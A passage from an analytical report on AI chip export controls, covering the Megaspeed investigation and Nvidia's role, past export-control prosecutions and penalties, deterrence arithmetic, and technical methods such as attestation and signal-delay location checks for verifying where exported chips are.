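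By Rietz's figures, the staff grew fourfold while applications fell to a quarter of their earlier number, so applications per employee fell to about a sixteenth. Hiring accounts for only half of that improvement in proportional terms. A government that cannot afford many more officials can still give each case more attention by requiring fewer licenses.

### How much BIS can check

The US rule of November 2026 requires licenses for advanced chips going to five more countries. BIS must handle these applications on top of its existing work on goods such as machine tools and aircraft parts. In 2025 it had roughly 500 to 600 employees for licensing, rule-writing and enforcement combined. Congress gave it about $191 million for the 2025 fiscal year and about $235 million for 2026, well short of the $303 million the administration had requested.

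The shortage is most obvious abroad. BIS made around 1,500 end-use checks worldwide in the 2023 fiscal year, including visits before and after shipment, for all controlled goods. As recently as 2025, a single export control officer based in Singapore covered Southeast Asia, where most of the alleged chip smuggling routes run. One officer could not have counted the servers in every large data center there, let alone made unannounced return visits.

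Former officials blame their superiors more than the budget. According to a CBS News report quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026), dozens of investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China nearly stopped in 2025. One former official said that "cases died inside Commerce." Investigators grew so frustrated with interference from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others that they began taking cases to the FBI.

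If this is accurate, lack of staff was not the main problem, since the agents had cases they wanted to pursue. But it would not establish a motive. Former officials also describe "chaos" and "micromanaging" in CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026), and a badly run department can stall an investigation even if no one wants to protect the suspect.

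Most of the accusers are unnamed, and people who left an unhappy workplace may remember the worst of it. A BIS spokesman said enforcement was at an all-time high. Prosecutors brought several large chip cases in 2025 and 2026, so not every investigation was stopped. But those prosecutions are consistent with the former officials' account that agents kept cases going by taking them to another agency. The number of investigations BIS opened, closed and handed over each year would be a better test than the number of indictments.

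### The Megaspeed investigation

The accusations against Commerce's leaders focus on Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore. US authorities suspect it of helping to move Nvidia's advanced chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, prosecutors have not charged it, and no court has found that it broke the law.

Megaspeed bought at least $4.8 billion worth of equipment containing Nvidia technology between June 2024 and February 2026, according to trade records cited in YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026). That is nearly twice what Company-1 bought from Super Micro. At the price Lui allegedly paid for his servers, $4.8 billion would buy about 17,000 servers with some 136,000 chips, although newer servers cost more. These purchase figures don't show how many chips, if any, went on to China.

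The Commerce and Justice departments confirmed the investigation in a joint statement on November 16, 2026. The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026), an AFP report, gives the investigation's main dates. The table lists these dates along with events from other accounts, several of which are collected in Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

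| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce begins investigating Megaspeed | Joint statement |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | Joint statement |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on a "no sell" list; US agents visit the company and interview its executive Alice Huang | Joint statement |
| August 2025 | Nvidia's general counsel emails the investigators | Unnamed officials |
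| August 2025 | Alice Huang leaves Megaspeed | Megaspeed |
| September 2025 | Singapore asks the United States for help with its own inquiry | Officials quoted in the press |
| Late 2025 | Commerce stops work on the case | Unnamed officials |
| By November 2026 | The Justice Department leads a criminal investigation | Joint statement |

The agents made the June visit with local law enforcement, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). But Singapore said that it had received only "limited information or assistance" from the United States after its own request in September. American inspectors need the host government's cooperation to enter a data center, so giving Singapore so little help risked making the next visit harder to arrange.

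Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed within about a month of the government's request for records. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later told senators that the decision followed inspections of Megaspeed's data centers. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, quotes him as saying that Megaspeed seemed not to want Nvidia to look at "some of the boxes". That reluctance was a strong warning sign, and Nvidia acted on it. It is less clear whether Nvidia would have inspected so closely if the government had not already been asking questions.

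The listing may also have had limited effect. The trade records run until February 2026, eight months after the listing. Some of the equipment recorded in those months may already have been on order, or Megaspeed may have bought it from companies other than Nvidia, which sells most of its chips to server makers. Banning one company by name also does little to stop its affiliates if the seller doesn't know they are connected. Huang said Nvidia was still investigating companies linked to Megaspeed, including affiliates it had learned about from recent press reports.

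### Nvidia's contact with the investigators

The joint statement describes an orderly transfer in which the Justice Department took the lead after the June visit. It leaves out an episode that The New York Times had reported a week earlier. Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) reproduces much of that report. In August 2025, Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, emailed the BIS agents on the case to ask about it. He wrote that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them.

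Companies often talk to investigators, and Commerce had asked Nvidia for records only three months before, but the email alarmed the agents because it named their superior. They declined to meet Nvidia and forwarded the messages to Kessler, who told them to continue to follow procedure strictly, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*.

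Some officials still thought that Kessler's dealings with Nvidia broke procedure and could taint the case. The Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its work. According to the Times, officials then moved the case to protect it from accusations of undue influence, and the criminal investigation continued. Headlines saying that Nvidia's intervention halted the inquiry can therefore mislead, although they get the order of events right. The transfer may still have delayed the investigation, because new investigators had to learn a case that the BIS agents had worked on for months.

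YAC News, a small outlet citing a story on Yahoo Finance, reports that Commerce told the investigators in 2025 to clear all contact with Nvidia through Kessler. The instruction came weeks after Teter had telephoned him. Commerce also ordered them not to name Megaspeed in external communications. The department has not said who gave the instruction about Nvidia or whether it affected the investigation, and YAC News notes that the timing doesn't prove the call led to the instruction.

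A single point of contact can be sensible, since it stops agents from giving a company inconsistent answers or revealing what they know. But Kessler was an odd choice. He is a political appointee, he had already spoken to Nvidia's lawyer, and his bureau also decides Nvidia's license applications. A career lawyer or a prosecutor could have done the job without raising these doubts. The ban on naming Megaspeed would also have hampered any exchange with Singapore if it covered foreign governments.

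Nvidia says Teter contacted the department to provide information, understand the rules and help stop illegal transshipment. A Commerce official said Kessler never directed the agents to share information with Nvidia. Both statements are consistent with the email, but neither explains why Nvidia needed to mention the agents' boss if its question was legitimate.

None of this is evidence of bribery. Public Trust Tracker, which follows the case, lists no payment to any official. According to Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026), Democrats in Congress are examining whether Nvidia's contacts influenced the investigation, and Lutnick's family finances are under separate scrutiny. A financial interest in the outcome would be a conflict of interest, but scrutiny alone doesn't prove that one exists. The reporting best supports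 the conclusion that Nvidia had unusual access to the top of the bureau and that the bureau handled that access badly.

Members of the administration have also criticized Commerce. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the department of ignoring reports that Megaspeed was moving Nvidia technology to China. President Trump defended Lutnick but conceded that "he might have delayed it". Bessent's department later helped write the November chip rule, work that BIS would normally do itself, so his accusation comes from a rival of Commerce.

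### Jensen Huang's undisclosed relationship

Huang has acknowledged a relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who is not related to him. US officials believe she worked for Chinese intelligence, and China has called the claims smears. Whether or not she was a spy, Huang had a conflict of interest, because he led the company that made the chips and had a private tie to a manager at a large customer.

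The usual remedy is to tell the board and stay out of decisions about that customer. Huang did not tell the board. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I did not volunteer my affairs to the board of directors or the company," and added that the directors had not asked him directly until recently. They could hardly have been expected to ask about a relationship they didn't know about, so nobody could have arranged for someone else to decide on sales to Megaspeed.

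To establish whether the relationship affected any sale, investigators would need to know whether Huang took part in allocating chips to Megaspeed and whether his staff treated the company more leniently because of him. The "no sell" listing is some evidence that his staff did not, at least by June 2025, but it is little evidence of how they treated Megaspeed the year before, when it was already buying. Huang says he never gave Alice Huang sensitive or confidential information.

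Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation on November 8, 2026. Huang resigned later that week but was chief executive again by the time he testified in December. He told senators that Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make administration officials available to reassure the board about his return.

That offer is awkward during a criminal investigation of one of Nvidia's customers. Prosecutors may need evidence from Nvidia's staff, and the White House was signaling that it wanted the company's leader reinstated. There is no sign that anyone told the prosecutors to be lenient. On the day of the Senate hearing, a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

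The government may also have failed to warn Jensen Huang. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he says he never received a defensive briefing about Alice Huang. Such a briefing warns someone that a foreign service may be targeting them. Yet unnamed sources say officials briefed Trump about the relationship in October 2025 and circulated a classified memo about it before his trip to China in May 2026. Trump denies having heard of it at the time of the trip. Investigators sometimes withhold a defensive briefing to avoid alerting a suspect, but American agents had already interviewed Alice Huang by October 2025.

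### The December hearings

Huang spent more than 11 hours behind closed doors with two House committees on December 1. Brian Mast, who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, afterwards accused him of "willful blindness" about national security (de Guzman, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang to Face Senators in Televised Hearing*). The phrase resembles the legal test for knowledge in American export rules, but Mast was giving a politician's opinion, and nobody has applied the test to Nvidia.

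Two days later, Huang publicly conceded that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia's chips into China. He said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. This defense concerns only what he and Nvidia believed, but under the law a company can have knowledge of a violation without being sure of it. The important questions are therefore what Nvidia's staff had noticed before June 2025 and whether anyone reported it to senior managers.

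Huang also argued that diversion happens further down the supply chain, after server makers have built the chips into computers and sold them. When asked about companies that rent out computing power, he said the users were "not my customers". He has a point, because Nvidia often has no contract with the final user. But Nvidia could look inside boxes at Megaspeed's data centers, which suggests that it has more influence over indirect customers than its contracts alone give it.

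His written statement lists new safeguards, including a chief compliance officer, a vice president of global intelligence, a board committee on national security and export controls, and software called Fleet Intelligence for detecting smuggling. The chief security officer will report directly to Huang, which gives security more influence inside the company but would not help with a problem that involves Huang. The board committee could help with such a problem if compliance staff can go to it without asking him first.

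Senators of both parties were unconvinced. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, demanded that Nvidia preserve its records, and Pete Ricketts, another Republican, called for subpoenas of board members. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, wanted to know why the government had let Huang put profit ahead of security (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Lutnick is the obvious person to ask, and the committee has authorized a subpoena in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17. Senators can then ask him who restricted the agents' contact with Nvidia and why.

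## Penalties and the incentives they leave

Congress has questioned Nvidia's chief executive about Megaspeed but has not penalized his company. In 1988 it went further and banned Toshiba Machine's products from the United States for three years. A Japanese court had already fined Toshiba Machine about $15,700, less than a thousandth of the price of the first four milling machines. That fine alone would have given an exporter no financial reason to refuse the sale.

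### Japan's fine and America's sanctions

In March 1988 the Tokyo District Court convicted Toshiba Machine and two of its managers of breaking Japan's Foreign Trade Control Law. It fined the company 2 million yen and gave both managers suspended prison sentences. Ryuzo Hayashi, who according to Wicken had gone to Moscow to negotiate the sale, received ten months, and Hiroaki Tanimura, a former deputy director of an engineering department, received a year.

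These sentences covered only parts and software, because the three-year limit for prosecuting the machine sales had expired before the arrests. A Foreign Ministry official quoted by the Los Angeles Times thought the sentences looked light because this was a first offense, and added that the two men had acted for the company and not for personal gain. Acting for the company is a weak reason for leniency in an export case, since a dishonest exporter depends on employees who will break the law for it.

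By the time of the verdict, Japan had raised both the maximum prison term and the time limit for prosecution to five years. The new time limit would have covered every machine. The trade ministry had also barred Toshiba Machine from trading with communist countries for a year, although it later lifted the ban for China. Losing those orders probably cost the company more than the fine did.

Toshiba Machine's president resigned in May 1987. The parent company's chairman, Shoichi Saba, and its president, Sugiichiro Watari, resigned on July 1, the day after the US Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban Toshiba's and Kongsberg's products. Prosecutors charged neither of them, and Toshiba said they had known nothing about the sale that led to their resignations.

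The scandal's effects in Norway are hard to separate from those of Kongsberg's financial troubles. The company was already failing, and in 1987 the government broke it up, keeping the defense business and selling most of the civilian divisions. Parliament passed a new export control law that December, with prison terms of up to five years for illegal exports. Wicken quotes the defense minister, Johan Jørgen Holst, as saying he could not remember a similar case that had provoked such a strong American reaction.

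The Senate's ban would have shut Toshiba out of one of its largest markets, but the Reagan administration opposed it. In a September statement (Reagan Library, 1987), the administration argued that the real problem was weak national export controls, which allied governments had to fix. Toshiba apologized in full-page newspaper advertisements and hired Washington lobbyists. Its American employees and American companies that relied on its components also lobbied against the ban.

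Congress finally passed much narrower sanctions in the trade act of August 1988. They barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading subsidiary from selling to the United States and from receiving federal contracts for three years. The two parent companies were barred only from federal contracts, with exceptions for some defense goods and existing orders. Toshiba had allies in this fight because so many Americans bought from it or worked for it. A small trading firm such as Wako Koeki would have had none, though it also had much less to lose in the American market.

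### Nuclear suppliers in court

German courts were just as lenient with an earlier group of exporters. *Der Aufstieg Pakistans zur Atommacht und der Beitrag deutscher Unternehmen* (Ricke, 2012) describes how Albrecht Migule, a Freiburg businessman, sold Pakistan a complete factory for making uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. He shipped it in 62 consignments between 1977 and 1980, declaring them as equipment for a chemical plant. His three contracts were worth about 15.1 million marks. In 1985 a court gave him an eight-month suspended sentence and ordered him to pay 30,000 marks, or 0.2 percent of the contracts' value.

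The maximum sentence at the time was only three years. By 2012 it was five years, or 15 in especially serious cases. The table lists the main sentences for people who supplied Pakistan or Libya, drawn mostly from Ricke and from Albright and Rietz.

| Year | Supplier | Goods | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Albrecht Migule | Uranium hexafluoride factory | Eight months, suspended; 30,000 marks |
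| 1990 | Rudolf Ortmayer | Nuclear fuel equipment and tritium | Five years |
| 1992 | Gotthard Lerch and Otto Heilingbrunner | Documents for making enrichment equipment | Acquitted |
| 1997 | Martin S. | About 9,500 centrifuge magnets and other parts | Two years, suspended |
| 1998 | Ernst Piffl | Centrifuge scoops and other parts | Three years and nine months; 432,000 marks |
| 2005 | The head of "Firm V." | Carbon fiber and vacuum equipment | Seven years and three months; his firm forfeited 150,000 euros |
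| 2005 | Henk Slebos | Dual-use goods for Pakistan | One year, mostly suspended; a fine |
| 2007–08 | Gerhard Wisser and Daniel Geiges | Piping system for Libya | Terms of up to 18 years, suspended; mostly house arrest |
| 2008 | Gotthard Lerch | Gas-handling system for Libya | Five years, or five and a half by another account; 3.5 million euros |
| 2012 | The Tinners | Centrifuge parts and expertise for Libya | Urs about four years and Marco a shorter term, both already served; Friedrich two years' probation |

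The reforms that followed the Rabta scandal did much to lengthen German sentences. Ricke calls the 2005 sentence of more than seven years the longest a German court had imposed for a proliferation offense, but considers Migule's crime far more serious. The later courts could still punish only what prosecutors could prove within the time limit, so a sentence often covered only a fraction of the trade.

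Several cases depended on evidence in another country. In the 1980s Lerch and Heilingbrunner, senior staff at Leybold-Heraeus, allegedly had a Swiss company build equipment for Pakistan's enrichment plant. Switzerland refused legal assistance on the export charge, so prosecutors in Cologne could charge the two men only with unfair competition, for taking technical documents to Switzerland for their own benefit. The court found too little proof even of that. In Ortmayer's case, the judges set aside 23 shipments of a zirconium alloy, totaling about 26 metric tons, because it was unclear whether the government had validly adopted the export list that covered the alloy.

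Secrecy caused more trouble in the Libya cases. A Mannheim court halted Lerch's first trial in 2006 because the prosecution had not given the defense all the relevant files. By the time a Stuttgart court convicted him, the case had lasted almost four years. According to a US consulate cable published by Scoop, the judge suspended a year of the sentence to compensate for the delay. Lerch had already spent 22 months in custody before the verdict, so he was unlikely to return to prison.

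He had to pay 3.5 million euros, roughly what the network had paid him, so he lost his earnings but faced no further financial penalty.

In the Tinners' case, the Swiss government had destroyed most of the evidence and the United States had refused legal assistance. The judges thought the sentences, about a fifth of the maximum, were too low, and objected most to the leniency toward Friedrich, whom they saw as the ringleader. They still accepted the plea bargain because a full trial might have collapsed. They also could not establish what had happened to the 25.6 million Swiss francs the family had apparently received, because most of the accounts were gone.

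Urs and Marco spent longer in custody than almost anyone else in the network, even though they had helped the CIA expose it. Only Tahir, whom Malaysia held for four years without charge under a security law, was detained for a comparable time. South African prosecutors dropped the charges against Johan Meyer in return for his testimony, which gave an insider a much clearer reason to cooperate.

### Sentences for chip smuggling so far

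The AI chip cases are newer, and few have reached sentencing. *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports that on June 12, 2026, a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips to China. The extra day helps the defendant because federal prisoners can earn time off for good conduct only if their term is longer than a year.

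The maximum prison sentence is 20 years for violating the Export Control Reform Act and 10 for smuggling. In the Janford Realtor case, prosecutors could also seek up to 20 years for each count of money laundering, according to Fortune (2025). Judges rarely impose sentences close to these totals. The Justice Department's *Electrical Engineer Sentenced to More Than Five Years in Prison* records a 63-month sentence in an earlier case over chips with military uses. That defendant also had to pay $362,698 to the tax authorities, so the export offenses may not account for the whole sentence.

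Alan Hao Hsu faced up to ten years in prison for smuggling when he pleaded guilty. According to Covering Katy News, he agreed to cooperate, which could reduce his sentence. In the Super Micro case, Wally Liaw has yet to stand trial and Willy Sun is awaiting sentencing.

Government secrecy has also complicated one of these prosecutions. Kenneth Hoyt, a federal judge in Houston, ordered the Justice Department to produce internal White House communications about allowing Nvidia chips into China. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* describes the order as a serious obstacle because it effectively made the president part of the prosecution team. Prosecutors would have had to choose between handing over sensitive records and putting the case at risk.

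Hoyt withdrew the demand in June 2026 and postponed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). Defense lawyers can still ask a jury why their clients should go to prison for selling chips that the government now licenses for sale to China. Legally, the rules at the time of the export apply. Liz Cannon, who used to supervise such cases at the Justice Department, suggested that a licensing officer could testify that the president's comments had not changed those rules.

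### What Cadence paid

The clearest recent example of corporate liability is Cadence Design Systems, a California company that makes tools for designing chips. In July 2025 it agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to break export controls and to pay more than $140 million in criminal and civil penalties. Between 2015 and 2021 it had supplied design software and hardware to China's National University of Defense Technology, which the US government had blacklisted because of its work on supercomputers for nuclear weapons research. The university bought under another name, Central South CAD Center.

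Some of Cadence's staff in China knew who the customer was. The head of sales there told colleagues in 2015 to use the center's name when writing in English and the university's name only in Chinese characters. The employees hid the customer's identity from the compliance team, but their knowledge still made the company liable. Prosecutors announced charges only against the company.

Cadence's sales to the university came to about $45 million, and it paid roughly three times that in penalties. That is severe for sales to a single customer, although a company of Cadence's size could easily afford it.

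### When a fine outweighs the profit

Under US export law, a civil fine can reach twice the value of the sale. Suppose a sale of value V earns a profit of mV, where m is the profit margin, and the firm has a chance p of paying the full fine. The expected fine is 2pV, which exceeds the profit only if p is greater than m/2. On a $10 million sale with a 10 percent margin, the profit is $1 million and the full fine is $20 million, so the firm breaks even at a 5 percent chance of paying it.

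The table gives the chance of paying each penalty at which an illegal sale would break even. A firm with a lower chance of paying would expect to profit from the sale.

| Penalty | At a 10% margin | At a 50% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the value of the sale | 5% | 25% |
| Twice the value, with the goods seized before the buyer pays | 3.3% | 16.7% |
| About three times the value, as Cadence paid | 3.2% | 16% |
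| Twice the profit | 50% | 50% |
| Toshiba Machine's fine, 0.09% of its first sale | Never reached | Never reached |

At a 10 percent margin, Toshiba Machine would have made about $1.7 million on the four machines, more than 100 times the fine. Even if the company had known it would be fined, the fine would have exceeded its profit only at a margin below 0.09 percent. The court imposed the fine for the sale of parts and software, so the comparison is slightly unfair to the court, but no court ever fined the company for the machines. A fine of twice the machines' value would have been nearly $35 million.

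Whether a fine is based on the value of a sale or the gain from it makes a large difference to deterrence. Hao Global faced a criminal fine of up to twice its gross gain, according to the US Department of Justice. If the court counted only profit as gain, the maximum fine would deter a calculating firm only if the firm put its chance of having to pay above 50%. This threshold is the same at any profit margin, because the fine rises in proportion to the profit.

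Smugglers' margins are probably well above 10 percent. Prosecutors put the Keelung group's profit at about $287,000 for each server that reached China. A dealer who sells a server for twice its cost has a margin of 50 percent, so even a fine of twice the sale's value would need a 25 percent chance of being imposed to offset the profit. Margins on software are also high, because another copy costs the maker almost nothing.

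The calculation also assumes that the firm can pay the fine. A shell company with $1 million in the bank that makes a $10 million sale can lose only that $1 million and whatever it earned on the sale, so the main deterrent for its owner is prison.

### What an employee stands to gain or lose

A salesperson weighs the risk differently from the company. Suppose the $10 million sale earns the salesperson a $100,000 bonus. The company would pay the fine, so if the worst the salesperson faced were dismissal and $300,000 in lost earnings, the sale would look worthwhile unless the chance of discovery exceeded one in three. The company's threshold was only 5 percent, so an honest board could forbid a sale that its sales staff still had a financial reason to make.

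Prison can reverse this. If the same salesperson would give up $5 million to avoid a prison term and a ruined career, the break-even chance falls to 2 percent, and the employee should be more cautious than the company. Putting a dollar value on prison is artificial, but a fine that falls only on the company gives its employees little reason to refuse, unless the company dismisses them or cuts their bonuses in response.

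At Toshiba Machine, by contrast, the company kept the profit, while Hayashi and Tanimura got criminal records for a sale that apparently earned them nothing personally. They may have expected their loyalty to help their careers. At Kongsberg, the Data Division was facing closure, so its employees risked losing their jobs if they turned the order down. The threat of being fired for accepting it would have done little to deter them.

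Penalties also come long after managers receive their bonuses. Seven years passed between Toshiba Machine's contract and the verdict. A manager who expects to retire or change employers before a verdict may assume that others will have to deal with the fine.

Heavy corporate penalties can even encourage a firm to protect a dishonest employee. Ortmayer was managing director of NTG until its owner dismissed him for embezzlement. According to Ricke, the firm did not report him because it feared an investigation would uncover his illegal exports. The company doctor, who had heard about them, went to the authorities in February 1988. American agencies try to counter this incentive by reducing penalties for companies that report their own violations.

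### Do penalties deter?

These cases offer little evidence about deterrence, partly because people who were deterred never appear in court records. Research on ordinary crime generally finds that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence does. That may apply even more strongly to exporters, who have time to weigh the risk before they fill in a form.

Some insiders clearly did think about the risk of getting caught. Ricke reports that an official at the licensing office told Ortmayer that he could not count on a license for his zirconium alloy, but that nobody could tell it from stainless steel by looking at it. Ortmayer declared it as stainless steel and did not apply for a license. In the case of the blocked Thai order, Stanley Yi Zheng allegedly warned his associates that references to China would attract the US government's attention. According to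 Fortune (2026), he then reassured them: "We just talk about it, no one can hold it as evidence against us." If the messages are genuine, he knew that the sale was illegal and badly misjudged the risk of leaving evidence.

Mild punishment did not stop the repeat offenders. Lerch supplied Libya after his acquittal in 1992, and Slebos kept buying for Khan's laboratory for years after his first conviction in 1985. In the Hao Global case, the smugglers may mainly have learned what to hide from the seizure in Atlanta, which came without an arrest. Prosecutors say they responded by putting false labels on the chips.

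Albright and Rietz count upwards of 50 key people in Khan's network, most of whom were never prosecuted. This gives reason to doubt their argument that the Tinners' conviction strengthened deterrence. The six people convicted in Germany, Switzerland and South Africa over the Libyan order make up at most 12 percent of those key people, even though Libya had opened its program to investigators. The chance of conviction must have looked much lower while the network was still secret.

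Investigations can also stop a trade directly, whether or not they deter others. Martin S. ran a business that his father-in-law, a friend of Khan's, had built by supplying Khan's laboratory. After customs investigators searched the business in 1993, its trade with Pakistan ended and the companies involved closed.

Lawmakers have nevertheless continued to increase penalties. In January 2026 the German parliament turned many violations of foreign trade law from administrative offenses into crimes. PwC Deutschland expects the change to raise companies' liability risks considerably (*Germany*, 2026). Harsher penalties do not by themselves make a conviction more likely.

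Ricke's figures suggest how low the chance of discovery could be in Germany. In about 2012 the authorities carried out roughly 1,000 foreign trade audits a year, although tens of thousands of firms traded abroad. If there were 20,000 such firms, the average firm would have had a 5 percent chance of being audited in any year. That would equal the break-even chance of discovery for a 10 percent margin only if every audit uncovered every illegal sale, but auditors had no right to search the premises and relied on the firm to hand over complete records. Ricke considered prevention more important than prosecution and wanted customs investigators to use their power to seize goods before an illegal export, which they had gained in 2007, as much as possible.

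## Checks that do not rely on the exporter's documents

Most of the checks in these cases compared one document with another, or with something the buyer had prepared for the visit. AI accelerators can be checked differently because they are computers. An inspector can switch one on, and a working chip, unlike a centrifuge casing, can prove its identity over a network and help to show roughly where it is. In December 2026 Congress was close to requiring checks on exported chips, though not necessarily the strongest ones.

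### Random inspection with the power on

BIS already makes physical visits to carry out post-shipment verifications, and Nvidia says it will continue its own at customers' sites. A visit is much harder to stage if the inspectors choose machines at random and switch them on.

Suppose a warehouse holds 2,000 servers, and a tenth of them are dummies. An inspector picks 30 at random and powers on each one. The chance that all 30 are real is about 0.9^30, or 4 percent, so the inspector has about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one dummy. That chance would be almost the same if a tenth of 20,000 servers were dummies, because when the stock is large, its size hardly affects the result.

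The table gives the chance of finding at least one dummy for other shares and samples.

| Share of dummies | 10 switched on | 30 switched on | 100 switched on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 99% |
| 10% | 65% | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Checking a small sample of machines is likely to miss a small diversion. If only 1 percent of the machines were dummies, the inspector would have to switch on about 300 to have a 95 percent chance of finding one. But in the Super Micro case, the U.S. Attorney's Office alleges that the defendants staged thousands of dummies. If most of the machines in that warehouse were fake, an inspector who switched on five would almost certainly have found a dummy.

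Counting boxes or stickers is unlikely to expose good dummies, even if the auditors count every machine in the building. If f is the share of machines that are dummies, n is the number examined, and d is the chance that the test exposes a dummy when one is examined, the chance of discovery is 1 − (1 − fd)^n. Powering on a machine makes d close to 1, but a count makes d close to zero when the dummy is a good replica in the right box with the right serial number on its label. The chance of discovery is then close to zero too.

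The calculation also assumes that every server is equally likely to be chosen. If a warehouse manager picks the 30 servers and at least 30 real ones remain, he can show the inspector only those. The inspector should choose from a list that comes from the manufacturer's shipping records and covers every server sold to that customer, because a list from the customer may leave out the missing servers.

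An insider who chooses the auditor can undermine even a properly random sample. The 96 percent falls to 48 percent if the auditor would report a dummy only half the time, and to zero if he would never report one.

Neither BIS nor Nvidia appears to have published what a visit costs or said whether its inspectors switch machines on. Electricity should not be a serious obstacle for air-cooled servers, since one at full load draws about as much as four electric ovens. Liquid-cooled machines are harder to test in a warehouse. One team would need about two working days to test 30 servers at half an hour each. Some real servers will fail to start, so the inspectors would need to open those before accusing anyone.

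Visits are probably the scarcest resource, because BIS makes only around 1,500 end-use checks a year for all controlled goods. Suppose it visited one data center in ten each year. An operator that had replaced a tenth of its servers with dummies would then have a slightly under 10 percent chance of being caught each year. If the fine were twice the sale's value, that would be enough to offset a profit margin of 10 percent, which requires a 5 percent chance, but not a margin of 50 percent, which requires 25 percent.

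### Electronic proof of identity

A chip can carry its identity inside it, unlike a sticker, which can be moved from one machine to another. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret cryptographic key. In a check called attestation, a verifier sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with its key, and the verifier tests the signature against the manufacturer's records. The number is new each time, so a recording of an earlier reply won't work. A valid signature proves that the reply came from something that holds the key, which is normally only that chip.

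Grunewald explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that modern GPUs already have this feature. The technology has been used commercially, and researchers have demonstrated it for AI security on the H100. The extra cost per chip should therefore be low, but someone has to keep an accurate register of which buyer received each chip.

Nvidia's monitoring tool supports attestation only on the company's two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which relays a Tech Times report. Blackwell includes the B200 and B300. The H100s and H200s in most of the American prosecutions are older, so the tool cannot yet verify them this way.

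In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key, which could let another device pass as that chip. Smugglers have that access, though extracting a key would take far more skill than moving a sticker.

Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy in small-scale tests. That is promising, but small tests provide little evidence about error rates across a large fleet. If the method wrongly rejected one genuine chip in a thousand, checking 100,000 of them would produce 100 false alarms. Someone would also have to record each fingerprint before the chip was sold, and a false entry would defeat the check.

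### Measuring distance by signal delay

Proof of a chip's identity does not show where it is. GPS is a poor way to locate it, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, because people can fake GPS signals and the real ones often can't get through a data center's walls. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early comparison of methods by Grunewald's institute, IAPS, found checks based on signal delay the most promising.

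In such a check, a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a message to the chip and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so the chip can be no farther from the landmark than light travels in half the round-trip time.

If a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur gets a signed reply from a chip after five milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 750 kilometers away. A reply from Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur, would take at least 17 milliseconds. So if the signature is genuine, the chip is not in China.

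The method is better at confirming that a chip is nearby than at proving that it has been moved. Congested networks and indirect cable routes delay replies, so a chip that is still in Malaysia may take 20 milliseconds to respond. Landmarks therefore need to be fairly close to the chips, and a slow reply is grounds for investigation but does not prove smuggling.

*The Chip Security Act*, a Foundation for American Innovation paper supporting the bill of that name, puts the median accuracy of these methods at about 60 miles. Voltgrid News reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University research center that assesses the methods in *Tracking AI Chips*, puts their accuracy at about 20 miles at best. Either figure is good enough to distinguish Malaysia from China but not to reliably separate two data centers in the same city, so an operator could move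 chips to an unapproved site nearby without the check detecting it.

The equipment would be cheap compared with the chips. Fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide, according to research cited by AI Frontiers. A former Intel firmware engineer told the publication that Nvidia would only need to update its firmware, the software built into the chip, and that this would take little work. No published budget covers the whole system, including the staff who would follow up suspicious results.

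Alphabet reportedly already uses something similar to track its own AI chips across its data centers (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*). But Alphabet is guarding its own property against theft, and it controls the buildings, the network and the people who install the software. An exporter checking a customer abroad may control none of these.

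### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

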